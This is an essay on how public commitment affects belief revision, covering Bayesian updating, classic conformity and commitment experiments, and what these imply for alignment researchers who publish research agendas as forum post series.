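# Public commitment and belief revision: why stated positions are hard to change, and what this means for alignment research published in series

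## Stated positions, private beliefs and what revision should look like

In social psychology, a public commitment is a statement that other people can see and trace to its author. Psychologists have long argued that people who take a position in front of others tend to revise it by less than the evidence warrants. Most applications of the idea are in persuasion, marketing and charity work, but it is equally relevant to researchers who argue publicly for ideas they are still forming. This happens often in AI alignment because many researchers in the field publish their arguments in instalments on web forums.

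Suppose a researcher has published three posts of a planned series. The first argues for a claim about how to make future AI systems safe, the next two build on it, and a fourth is in draft. A commenter then finds a serious objection to the first post. Given a few numbers, we can calculate fairly exactly how much the researcher's belief should change, but how it tends to change is an empirical question with a much less exact answer. The researcher may concede a detail and keep the claim, write a long reply full of new reasons for it, or lose confidence privately and publish the fourth post anyway.

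Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) defines as work to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. The review sorts the field into dozens of research agendas. An agenda is a set of linked questions and methods that depend on a shared bet about what will work. The debate agenda, for instance, depends on the bet that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for compellingly than false ones, so that people could get reliable work out of AI systems they do not trust by having them argue. If the bet is wrong, much of the agenda fails too. Researchers often present an agenda as a series of posts, each building on the earlier ones. Many of these series appear on LessWrong, a general web forum with a strong interest in reasoning and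 AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for technical alignment work that the LessWrong team opened in 2018. The two sites share a database. The Alignment Forum's founders chose a website over a conference or journal because they expected faster and more comprehensive peer review, according to a passage of theirs reproduced in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The site welcomes any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab, according to its guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Researchers can therefore publish an agenda early, before they know whether its bet is a good one.

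### How far the belief should move

The usual standard for revising a belief is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief has odds of 1 and an 80% belief has odds of 4. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) gives the rule in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

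The prior odds describe the belief before the new evidence and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

If the author was 70% confident that the agenda's central claim holds, the prior odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Suppose the chance that a commenter comes up with an objection this serious is perhaps 40% if the claim is false and 10% if it is true. The Bayes factor is then one quarter, and the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.58. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.58/(1 + 0.58), so the author should now be about 37% confident.

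An author who stops at 60% has under-revised, which means moving in the right direction but not far enough. Going from 70% to 60% lowers the odds from 2.33 to 1.5, which would be the right response to an objection that is only about 1.6 times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true. The author has treated a strong objection as a weak one, giving it about a third of its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, where separate pieces of evidence can be added together. The error is easy to underestimate because a drop of ten points looks like a real concession.

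The calculation uses only the prior odds and the Bayes factor, so what the author has published doesn't affect the result. Because the rule is a multiplication, the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't matter either. If the same objection had come in a private email before the first post went up, it should have multiplied the odds by the same factor. Any systematic difference between the two cases needs another explanation, and commitment is one candidate.

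The rule also applies repeatedly, with each posterior serving as the next prior. A second objection, twice as likely to come up if the claim is false, would take the odds from 0.58 to 0.29 and the author's confidence to about 23%. An author who had stopped at 60% after the first objection, then weighed the second correctly, would arrive at 43%. The early shortfall stays in every later estimate until something corrects it. Favorable evidence works the same way, so an experimental result three times likelier if the claim is true would lift the odds from 0.58 to 1.75, or 64%. A later estimate of 60% or more therefore does not by itself show stubbornness. The multiplication assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one piece of evidence gives no further information about whether the other will appear. Five commenters who repeat one objection have supplied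 roughly one piece of evidence, and an objection that the author had already weighed before settling on 70% should hardly move the figure at all.

In practice, the author has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which was given as four in this example. This means judging how much likelier the objection is if the claim is false than if it is true, and a wish to stand by the earlier posts can affect that judgement without leaving any visible mistake. An author who decides that the ratio is 1.6 can apply Bayes' rule correctly and finish at 60%. An outside observer who calls this under-revision is relying on a different estimate of the ratio, which may be wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by using tasks that have a known correct answer, but these tasks are much simpler than a research agenda.

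A 37% chance also does not mean that the author should stop. A research bet with a one in three chance of success can be well worth making, particularly if few other people are making it. But the fourth post should express less confidence, and the author should base less further work on the claim without testing it.

### The ordinary shortfall

People under-revise even when they have no earlier position to protect, and any estimate of the effect of commitment has to allow for this. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured this with decks of cards. A computer chose one of two decks with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and then stated the probability that it had come from each. Accurate answers raised their chance of a larger bonus.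 Across 500 participants and 16 strengths of evidence, people revised their beliefs too little when the card was strong evidence and too much when it was weak. Over-revision gave way to under-revision at the point where a card should have moved a 50% belief to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 1.

The team summarised the pattern in a formula. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people respond on average as though the strength of the evidence were 0.88 × S^0.76. For the objection in the example, S is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The formula reduces this to 1.13, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 instead of 4. Odds of 2.33 then fall to 0.75, and confidence falls to 43%.

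This stretches the result somewhat, because the participants began at 50% and cards are far easier to evaluate than arguments, but it gives a rough benchmark. We would expect somebody with no stake in the matter to end up at about 43%, six points above the correct 37%. The stubborn person's 60% is another 17 points higher, and that difference needs another explanation. General sluggishness is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because people in the card experiment over-reacted to weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar difference between reactions to weak and strong news in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. When participants saw three cards at once, they responded too little to the number of cards. People may well respond too little to the number of independent objections in a comment thread, too.

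Professional researchers also update too little. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists who estimated the size of published effects and later saw the results of large attempts to replicate them. Their beliefs moved in the right direction but not far enough. They were also good at predicting how their beliefs would change, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021). The team found no evidence that personal investment discouraged updating, which counts against the idea that caring about a view is enough to stop researchers from revising it. This is weaker evidence against a role for public commitment, because a psychologist can be invested in an effect without having publicly defended it, and answering a survey is less public than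 writing a post that others can comment on. Separating the influence of personal investment from that of public commitment requires experiments that vary whether people state a position and who sees them do it.

### Commitment and its neighbours

*Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) takes its definition of commitment from the psychologists Charles Kiesler and Joseph Sakumura: the "pledging or binding of the individual to behavioral acts". Stating a position is such an act. More broadly, a commitment is whatever ties a person to a position they have already stated or acted on, so that abandoning it has a downside. The author's three posts are public commitments. If the author had only written "70%" in a dated notebook, believing that nobody else would read it, that would be a private commitment, with a record to contradict but no audience. Consistency pressure is the pull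 towards agreeing with one's earlier statements, apart from any evidence for them. *Preferences for Consistency*, by the economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011), describes it as the familiar pressure to live up to a stand one has taken.

This pressure can affect what people believe or only what they say. An author who still believes the figure is 60% is mistaken, while one who has privately fallen to 37% but writes as though it were 60% has an accurate belief and misleads everyone else. The two look the same from outside, and much of the classic evidence does not distinguish them because it concerns compliance, or whether people go along with a request. Isenberg and Brauer report that public commitments produce more compliance than private ones and attribute this to greater accountability. This is good evidence about how people act when others are watching, but much weaker evidence that their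 beliefs have changed.

Several other effects can leave an author at 60%. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is arbitrary. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman generated a random number between 0 and 100, asked people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was greater, and then asked for an estimate. The random number affected the estimates, although nobody had endorsed it. Falk and Zimmermann distinguish anchoring from consistency, which concerns a person's own prior actions or statements and, in their account, involves reputation in a way that anchoring does not. The author's published "70%" could both anchor the new estimate and create pressure to stay consistent. One way to separate the two effects is to show the same figure to somebody who did not write it and see whether that person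 also stops at 60%.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. People can have this bias without stating their belief, so a silent reader who agreed with the first post is as prone to it as the author. Public commitment may well make it worse, though, by giving the author a motive to search for rebuttals.

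The sunk-cost effect is harder to separate from public commitment. It is the tendency to continue something because of the time or money already spent, when only future costs and benefits should count. In principle the two differ, since someone can spend a year on unpublished work without taking a public position, or post a one-line prediction on a forum with almost no effort. However, the economist Erik Eyster has modelled the sunk-cost effect as a preference for present actions that make past mistakes look justified, which is close to what psychologists say about people defending their earlier statements. An author who has published three long posts is subject to both effects, and it would be difficult to say how much of their reluctance to change position comes from each.

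Commitment devices use the same pull deliberately. Someone who pledges a share of their income to charity wants the pledge to bind them, because they expect to be tempted later. Isenberg and Brauer give the further example of survey respondents who answer more accurately after signing an oath of honesty. In these cases the person has already decided what they ought to do and needs help doing it. But a published claim about AI systems may be false, and being committed to it does not help its author find out.

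### Where the idea comes from

This line of research usually starts with Kurt Lewin's *Frontiers in Group Dynamics* (1947), which argued that making a decision, particularly as a member of a group, helps to fix later behaviour. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), Leon Festinger proposed a motive, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Kiesler and Sakumura then treated commitment as a variable in its own right in *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966), and Kiesler went on to develop a theory of what makes an act binding. Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984) introduced commitment to general readers as a principle of persuasion. In *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007), he singles out commitments that are active, public and voluntary, a description that fits forum posts fairly well. George Akerlof and William Dickens built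 cognitive dissonance into a formal economic model in 1982, and Eyster in 2002 and Leeat Yariv in 2005 modelled decision-makers with a direct taste for consistency. Falk and Zimmermann instead derived that taste from a wish to appear strong, to others or to oneself, and tested their account in experiments.

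## Experiments comparing public and private statements

The best-known comparison of public and private commitment comes from a study of conformity, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Deutsch and Gerard borrowed a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose participants had to match a line with one of three others while everybody else in the room agreed on a wrong answer. They had some students record their own answers before learning what the others thought, and varied how the students recorded them to test whether people hold to an answer more firmly when others can read it.

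### The line experiment

The participants were 101 psychology students at New York University, who believed they were taking part in a study of perception. Each made two series of 18 judgments. In the visual series the lines stayed in view while people answered, and in the memory series the experimenter removed them first. The task was easy enough that Asch's participants averaged well under one error when they worked alone. But on 12 judgments in each series, three other people all gave the same plainly wrong answer, and Deutsch and Gerard counted how many of these 24 times each student went along with them.

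They ran the task in two settings. In the face-to-face setting, the other three participants were confederates who announced their answers aloud. In the anonymous setting, four real students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed he was Subject No. 3, and an accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed what the other three had chosen.

Deutsch and Gerard compared four conditions that differed in whether and how students recorded their first judgments. Some students made no record. Some wrote on a Magic Pad, a tablet with a plastic cover that erases the writing when lifted, and wiped it after every judgment. The experimenters clearly told these students that nobody else would ever know what they had written. Others wrote on a sheet of paper that they did not sign and later threw away. The rest signed their sheets, knowing they would hand them to the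 experimenter after each series. The experimenters used the Magic Pad only in the anonymous setting.

Mean number of conforming errors, out of a possible 24:

| Record of the first judgment | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Magic Pad, erased each time | 3.90 | not run |
| Unsigned paper, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed paper, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Any kind of record reduced conformity. In the anonymous setting, the Magic Pad cut errors by about a third and paper by about three quarters. This study's only support for the claim that public commitment binds more than private commitment is the difference between the Magic Pad and signed paper, a comparison of 11 students with 13.

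The results for unsigned paper do not fit the claim. In the anonymous setting, students who wrote their answers on unsigned sheets that nobody was going to collect stuck to them as firmly as students who signed theirs, and in the face-to-face setting they apparently stuck to them more firmly. Deutsch and Gerard's explanation, which they called a hunch, was that students treated the unsigned sheet as public because somebody else might read writing that stays on a page. Questionnaires after the experiment give this some indirect support. Many students in the anonymous setting had not realised that the others couldn't identify their answers, so they clearly did not take privacy for granted.

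But Deutsch and Gerard thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and another fits them equally well. The Magic Pad differed from paper in how long the record lasted as well as in who might read it. Students who gave in to the group left a contradiction in their column of answers if they wrote on paper, but erased it seconds later if they used a Magic Pad. Perhaps a lasting record is harder to depart from even when only its writer will read it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could read each Magic Pad before the student erased it, or have students drop permanent records into a shredder.

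### How far to trust the significance tests

Deutsch and Gerard reported one-tailed tests, which count only differences in a direction chosen beforehand. The difference between the Magic Pad and signed paper was significant at the .001 level for all errors together and at the .01 level in the memory series. It was not significant in the visual series, where the means were 1.63 and 0.92. The memory series accounted for 1.81 of the 2.52-error difference between the two groups. Whatever made signed paper more binding therefore mattered mostly when students could no longer check the lines and were presumably less sure of themselves.

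In the face-to-face condition, the difference between unsigned and signed paper was also significant at the .01 level in the published tests, although it was not significant in either series alone. The difference was in the opposite direction from the one Deutsch and Gerard predicted. They had expected students to be bound more strongly by other people's expectations combined with their own than by their own alone. They don't discuss the reversal, and they describe the two kinds of paper as having essentially the same effect.

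The paper's text is probably a better guide here than its significance test. Deutsch and Gerard did not publish standard deviations, but the reported p-values allow a rough estimate. They treated the difference between 5.92 and 7.08 errors as significant at .001, which, with 13 students in each group, requires a standard deviation of less than about one error. But the difference between 5.92 and 3.90, which is nearly twice as large, reached only .05 in groups of similar size, which implies a standard deviation of two to three errors. The larger figure is easier to believe, because some people never go along with the group on Asch's task and others do so on most trials. If it is right, chance could easily have produced the face-to-face difference between unsigned and signed paper, but would produce a difference as large as the one between the Magic Pad and signed paper only about one time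 in a hundred.

### Holding to a correct answer

Because the task was so easy, the answers students wrote down were almost always correct, and holding to them made students more accurate. The experiment measured resistance to social pressure to give wrong answers. Under-revision would require a student to write down a wrong answer, see good evidence against it and keep it anyway, and nobody in the experiment did this.

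Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways the others could influence a student. Normative influence is pressure to meet expectations, including a person's expectations of himself. Informational influence is the use of other people's answers as evidence about the world. Three people who agree provide some evidence, though it is weak compared with seeing the line directly, and even in the anonymous setting students made more errors than Asch's participants had made alone. The researchers concluded that groups could use commitment to help their members think independently.

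Similarly, having published a correct claim might give an author the confidence to keep it when they meet a popular but mistaken objection. However, nothing in the procedure made the effect of commitment depend on whether the recorded answer was right. Commitment might protect wrong answers in the same way, but we cannot tell from the line experiment whether it does.

In a further condition, Deutsch and Gerard told 15 anonymous students that they belonged to a group competing for theatre tickets, and that every individual error would count against the group. These students averaged 12.47 conforming errors, more than twice as many as those outside a group, even though conforming made the group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 mentioned an obligation to the others. None of the 15 had recorded an answer beforehand, so we don't know whether signing a written answer would have made them keep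 to their own judgment.

The answers that students gave in front of the others may also have influenced their later answers. Students who began with the memory series, where giving in was easier, made 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the visual series. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that giving in once makes a person more likely to give in again. If so, people tend to continue as they began, whether they first kept to their own answer or gave in to the group.

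### From lines to opinions

Carl Hovland, Enid Campbell and Timothy Brock tested a situation closer to that of somebody who publishes an argument. Their study, *The Effects of "Commitment" on Opinion Change Following Communication*, appeared in 1957 in a volume about the order in which people hear the two sides of an issue. According to secondary accounts, school pupils received arguments on one side of a debate about lowering the voting age, then wrote down their own opinions. Some signed their statements and expected the school newspaper to publish them, while others wrote anonymously. All the pupils then received arguments for the other side. Those who expected publication moved less towards that side than those who wrote anonymously.

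Here the outcome is an opinion, and the pressure to change it comes from an argument instead of a group of people giving obviously wrong answers. There is no correct voting age to compare the pupils' answers with, but the two groups can be compared with each other. If they were comparable at the start, they had the same evidence at the end, so at least one group must have responded to something besides the evidence. It could in principle have been the anonymous pupils, who may have given way too easily to the most recent argument. The more natural reading is that the published pupils revised too little, since they had formed their opinions after hearing only one side.

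The result has two other possible explanations. A pupil who expects her opinion to be published may think harder before writing it, and so have more reasons to draw on when she encounters the opposing arguments. Or a pupil may privately change her mind but not say so on a questionnaire because her earlier opinion is about to appear under her name. Accounts that give only the direction of the result also leave its size unknown, which matters because many later arguments rely on this finding.

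Rosenbaum and Zimmerman (1959), in *Effect of External Commitment on Response to an Attempt to Change Opinions*, studied commitment that comes from outside the person. Like the Hovland study, theirs combined a commitment with a later attempt at persuasion. However, being tied to an opinion by somebody else is different from choosing to publish it, so even a strong effect of external commitment would not show that publication binds an author more than a private note does. The closest parallel on a research forum is perhaps an author whom others have begun to describe as the leading defender of a view.

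### Where publicity made little difference

Edith Bennett's *Discussion, Decision, Commitment, and Consensus in "Group Decision"* (1955) provided early evidence against the importance of publicity. Lewin had found that people changed their habits more after a group discussion that ended in a decision than after a lecture. His procedure combined discussion, a decision, a public show of hands, and the sight of others agreeing. Bennett varied these separately and measured students' willingness to volunteer for psychological research. According to secondary accounts, students volunteered more when they had made a decision and when they believed that most of their group agreed. Neither group discussion nor deciding in public reliably increased volunteering.

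Bennett's result is consistent with the line experiment, where writing down a judgment also had a large effect and signing it had no additional effect. But Bennett measured an action, and her students were deciding whether to do something new rather than defending an opinion against an argument. Her result is therefore limited evidence about how people treat objections to a published claim.

A later dissertation, Carter's *A Study of Prior Commitment, Dissonance, and Attitude Change* (1971), did measure attitudes. Carter studied 145 students at Wisconsin State University-Superior, which had just sharply raised tuition and fees for out-of-state students. Most students strongly opposed the increase. Carter had those in his experimental groups produce statements against their own views. In the high-commitment condition, students understood that their statements were for television and would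 identify them publicly. In the low-commitment condition, the proposed use was anonymous and involved no video. Students rated their attitudes before and after on scales between pairs of opposite adjectives.

If identifying people publicly with a statement pulls their beliefs towards it, the televised group should have moved further. The main analysis found no significant effect of publicity, and separate analyses of the individual scales produced some significant results but no consistent pattern. Carter also noticed that some students had slanted their speech outlines to reduce the conflict with their own opinions. This weakens the test, since a half-hearted speech commits the speaker to less. If the students divided evenly, each side of the publicity comparison had only about 72 people, so Carter could well have missed an effect smaller than roughly half a standard deviation.

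Related experiments gave mixed results. In *Studies in Forced Compliance*, Helmreich and Collins (1968) persuaded people to record statements strongly against their own views on an important issue. The conditions included an anonymous audio recording and a video recording that identified the speaker. Helmreich and Collins noted five earlier failures to find the attitude change that dissonance theory predicts when people wrote public, high-commitment essays, but later writers usually cite the 1968 experiment as one in which identified video statements did produce the change.

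"Public" has meant different things in different experiments. Replacing an anonymous audio tape with an identified video adds a name, a face and a more vivid record, and probably makes the statement harder to take back. Slichter (1974), in *The effect of public commitment on attitudes in consonant and dissonant situations*, complained that most earlier studies had inferred the effect of commitment from designs that partly confounded it with other variables. The Magic Pad has the same problem, because making the record erasable changed both its permanence and its privacy.

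Commitment may also keep people from changing their behaviour even when their beliefs change. Anthony Greenwald's *Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964) examined why persuasive messages sometimes change what people believe without changing what they do. This happened only among people who had committed themselves to an opposing position before the message. People who had made no such commitment changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. The researcher with three published posts might likewise accept the objection and continue to work as before. Experiments need to record both belief and behaviour to detect this, because recording only behaviour would make it look like stubbornness, and recording only belief would show no effect of commitment.

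### Later research

There appears to be no modern replication of the Magic Pad comparison, and no meta-analysis comparing the effects of public and private commitment on belief. The nearest recent work on attitudes is a 2009 study by Gopinath and Nyer of consumers' resistance to persuasion, which mainly helps show when public commitment matters. Much of the later research moved towards practical outcomes. *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson et al., 1992) cites longitudinal studies by Michael Pallak and colleagues in which a public commitment led people to use less energy for six months or more. The effect is impressive, but people can use less energy without changing their beliefs.

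Conformity researchers still compare public with private responses, and now take care to measure the two separately. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, a laboratory study from 2022, follows the psychologist Herbert Kelman in distinguishing public conformity from private acceptance. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) measured both in the same people and found that they conformed when answering privately as well as in front of a group. Some conformity therefore persists when the group cannot see the answers, and the paper attributes this part to informational influence.

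These experiments vary whether other people see a participant's later response. The line experiment also varied whether they could see the earlier one. Making the earlier response public can have the opposite effect to making the later one public. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (2021), 60 participants rated fractal images, learned what a partner of higher or lower rank preferred, and rated the images again. When the partner disagreed, participants shifted towards a superior's preference more in public than in private, so being watched made them less consistent with their first ratings.

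People often conform to a group even after recording a different judgment privately. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024), participants judged the characters in 20 short moral stories privately, then judged them again in front of confederates who took a different view. They aligned with the confederates 43% of the time. The rate varied widely between stories. For one about a dinner, 29 of 103 people changed their private judgment, while for one about a line, 64 of 102 did. The experiment had no group without a private record, so it cannot show how many more people would have conformed if they had written nothing down. It is also unclear how many participants changed their minds and how many just went along with the group.

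Theorists have recently begun to model the gap between a changed belief and a changed public position. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) simulates agents who see a fragment of evidence about an event and later see its full context. Each agent has a private evaluation separate from what it says publicly. The simulation gives all agents the same factual update and then varies the social cue, so any difference in their public statements must come from the cue. The experiments of the 1950s did not separate the factual update from the social cue. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so its results are not evidence that people behave this way.

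### Writing, being identified and being watched

The evidence is strongest for the effect of writing a judgment down. Every form of written record in the line experiment reduced conformity, and the reductions from writing on paper, more than four errors out of 24, are too large to depend on the details of the significance tests. Some of the effect occurs without an audience. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that even writing on the Magic Pad made students' first judgment less tentative and kept them from misremembering it after they heard the others. We should therefore expect the researcher's dated notebook entry of "70%" to make the researcher somewhat more reluctant to revise that estimate. The entry also preserves an accurate starting point, which the researcher needs to tell how far the estimate has moved.

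The evidence that being identified makes people hold to their positions is weaker. Hovland, Campbell and Brock found that pupils resisted changing their opinions more when they had signed a statement for publication, but signing made no difference in the anonymous line experiment, and neither Bennett nor Carter found a reliable effect of publicity. If Deutsch and Gerard's hunch is correct, the important difference is between a record that certainly nobody will read and one that somebody might, and adding a name has little further effect. Sharing a draft with two colleagues might then make its author nearly as reluctant to change position as posting it on a forum would, and using a pseudonym would help little. This extrapolates from 11 students with Magic Pads, so it deserves a direct test before anybody relies on it.

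Being watched can make people more or less likely to change their stated position, depending on what the audience wants. People gave up their own answers more often in front of an audience that disagreed with them. This may have been true even of students who had signed their answers, who made 2.52 errors face to face and 1.38 in the anonymous setting. An author who replies to an objection in a comment thread may feel pulled both towards readers who liked the original post and towards readers who find the objection convincing. Which pull is stronger probably depends on whose opinion the author values. Because both pulls come from the audience, the reply may be a poor guide to what the author now believes.

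## What makes a statement bind its author more strongly

The sheet of paper and the erasable pad in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment differed in both permanence and privacy. Charles Kiesler's *The Psychology of Commitment* (1971) treats such differences as separate factors. In his account, commitment is a matter of degree, and how strongly an act binds a person depends on the kind of act.

*Engagement et traitement de l'information dans le paradigme de la communication engageante*, a French doctoral thesis by Campourcy (2014), presents the theory as four postulates. The first is that people try to act in line with their attitudes. The second is that a committing act becomes hard to change, and so do the beliefs connected with it. The third is that these effects grow with the degree of commitment. The fourth is that the degree of commitment is the sum of five factors: how explicit the act is,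 how important it is to the person, how hard it is to undo, how often the person repeats it, and how freely they chose it. Kiesler considered free choice the most important factor.

The French psychologists Robert-Vincent Joule and Jean-Léon Beauvois objected that Kiesler had defined commitment by its consequences. They defined it instead by the conditions under which an observer can attribute an act only to the person who performed it. This definition helps explain why the five factors belong together. If someone repeatedly argues for a claim under their own name, without pay or pressure, it is hard to attribute the argument to anything but their own views.

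### Evidence for the five factors

An explicit act is one that is public or otherwise unambiguous. Even a brief spoken agreement can have a large effect on what people do later. Campourcy describes a 1975 experiment by Thomas Moriarty in which a stranger on a beach either asked people to watch his radio or just chatted with them. When an accomplice then tried to steal the radio, those who had agreed to watch it intervened more often. The effect doesn't seem to require a threat to reputation. In *Promises on the go*, a preregistered field experiment with German students, 63% of those who had promised to return at least half of a €4 payment did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable negative consequences for them. Only 22% of a control group, who decided whether to return money without making a promise, gave any back.

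There is less evidence that a statement becomes more binding as it becomes more public. Community-Based Social Marketing's *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City* describes a trial in which householders, after a home visit, committed themselves to saving energy, either privately or knowing that their names would appear with the results. After a month, the public commitment had reduced energy use. However, this trial compared some publicity with none. Emington (2012), in *Public Commitment to Exercise in Computer-Mediated Communication*, noted that nobody had tested whether different degrees of publicity produce different degrees of commitment. One trial that had come close, described in Community-Based Social Marketing's *The Effect of Mild and Strong Public Commitments on Energy Conservation*, used newspaper advertisements in Jackson, Michigan, which named some firms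 as participants in a conservation programme and also printed the energy savings of others. But with 23 firms in three groups, the trial could have detected only a very large difference, and it measured energy use, not belief.

An act's importance depends on its consequences and on how much money, time or effort it takes. *Buy In Effect* cites evidence that people often fail to follow through on a programme when enrolling was easy, which fits the idea that effort makes people more committed. The effect of importance on belief is harder to predict. People generally examine arguments more carefully when the subject matters to them, so a good objection could influence them more, even though they are also more reluctant to accept it.

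Robert Knox and James Inkster's 1968 study of racetrack betting is the usual example of how acts that are hard to undo bind people. According to the web page *Commitment*, people who had just placed a $2 bet were more confident in their horse than people who were about to place one. This doesn't isolate irreversibility, because only one group had acted. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert ran a better test in 2002, in which photography students each chose a print to keep and only some were allowed to exchange it. Those who couldn't exchange their print later liked it more. But liking a photograph is different from believing a claim, and forum posts fall between the two conditions because their authors can edit them but can't make readers forget them.

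The evidence on repetition is contradictory. Joule had people perform two acts in succession, both against their own views. In one set of experiments from 1991, their attitudes moved further towards the acts than after a single act, but in another set that year they moved less. Holmes had already warned in *An analysis of commitment* (1973) that commitment might not rise in a straight line with the number of acts. These results may also not apply to researchers who believe what they write, since their writing doesn't conflict with their views.

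There is more evidence that free choice strengthens commitment, though much of it concerns behaviour. Campourcy reports an experiment by Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen in which 40% of people gave bus money when told they were free to refuse, compared with 10% of those who were only asked. Choosing freely may also help people to persist. Hur, Woolley and Tu (2026) cite a study by Evan Polman and Sam Maglio in which nudging consumers towards an option made them more likely to choose it but less likely to stay engaged with it.

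Holmes also gave a reason to doubt that the factors simply add up. If someone has put a lot into a course of action, abandoning it looks like bad judgment whether or not they chose it freely. Freedom of choice should therefore matter less once the investment is large. A researcher whose supervisor assigned an agenda might be only weakly committed to it in the first month, but nearly as committed after two years of work as a colleague who chose it.

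### Why a larger payment weakens commitment

The most direct test of how freedom affects resistance to argument is Kiesler and Sakumura's *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966). They paid people different amounts to perform an act that agreed with their existing beliefs. Secondary accounts say the act was recording a speech and the payments were $1 and $5. Everyone then received a strong message arguing against those beliefs, and the better-paid group moved further towards it. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, so the experiment is better evidence that payment matters than of how much it matters.

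Kiesler and Sakumura predicted that people paid less to speak for a view they already held would resist an opposing message more, though we might expect a larger payment to make people more loyal to the view. They treated payment as an outside reason for the act. Suppose two students support a policy and each records a speech in favour of it, one for $5 and the other for $1. The student who received $5 can explain her speech by the money. The student who received $1 has little to explain hers by except her own conviction, so the speech commits her more strongly. Because a committing act also makes the connected beliefs harder to change, she should resist the opposing message more.

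The theory doesn't predict that the payment itself will change either student's opinion, because both said what they already thought and have nothing to reconcile. The two should differ only when somebody challenges their view. This makes the experiment different from studies in which people argue against their own beliefs. In those studies, too, low pay produces more attitude change than high pay only when people feel free to refuse, as *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* showed.

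The result could also be explained without commitment. The better-paid students may have suspected that a position was hard to defend if the experimenter would pay $5 for it, or they may have felt obliged to be agreeable when the opposing message arrived.

If Kiesler and Sakumura were right, an alignment researcher who defends an agenda in unpaid blog posts will be more committed to it than one who writes similar posts because an employer asked for them. But a salaried researcher also risks losing income or status by changing direction, a risk the students did not face. The theory covers only the commitment that comes from having made the statement.

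### When an attack strengthens the position

Kiesler also claimed that an attack can strengthen a committed person's position. Someone who can't easily take back an act may respond to criticism by bolstering (producing more reasons for the position instead of examining it) and may end up supporting it more actively than before.

His evidence was a field study with several colleagues, published in the 1971 book. According to secondary accounts, they asked young women to sign a petition in favour of providing birth-control information in schools, and some later received a leaflet attacking that position. The leaflet made women who had signed more willing to volunteer for the cause, but had no such effect on those who had not signed. The result is striking, but it comes from a single study, and people can volunteer for a cause without becoming more confident in their belief.

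Later research supports a narrower claim. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that people became more certain of an attitude after resisting an attempt to change it, but only if they believed the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. This increase in certainty also affected how well they resisted later attacks. The experiments tested resistance in general rather than public commitment, and people can become more certain of an opinion without adopting a more extreme one.

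Some increase in confidence after answering an objection may also be reasonable. A serious objection is more likely to fail if the claim is true, so a claim deserves more confidence when an objection to it fails on close inspection. But people can believe they have answered an objection well when their answer was poor. An author who is convinced by their own long reply to a commenter may therefore become more confident even if the reply doesn't deal with the objection.

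Whether certainty makes people harder to persuade is also unsettled. The three experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) found that certainty increased resistance when people's feelings about the subject were all positive or all negative, but reduced it when their feelings were mixed. In a master's thesis, *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, DeAngelis (2012) argued that the studies usually cited for the link had not properly tested it. She used a mild manipulation to try to raise some participants' certainty, having them think about the topic, then gave them a persuasive message a week later. She found no sign that certainty affected how much they changed their minds.

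### Who is most affected

The same statement may commit some people more than others. Gopinath and Nyer (2009), in *The effect of public commitment on resistance to persuasion*, studied this in two experiments with consumers, examining five variables: how certain people were of their attitude, how important the issue was to them, how susceptible they were to others' opinions, how much they preferred to be consistent, and how close they were to the source of the opposing information.

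Gopinath and Nyer confirmed that certainty and importance mediate the effect of public commitment. Stating an opinion publicly apparently makes people more certain of it and makes the issue matter more to them, which makes them harder to persuade. If publicity increases importance, the two are not independent, and adding them in Kiesler's sum may count part of the same effect twice.

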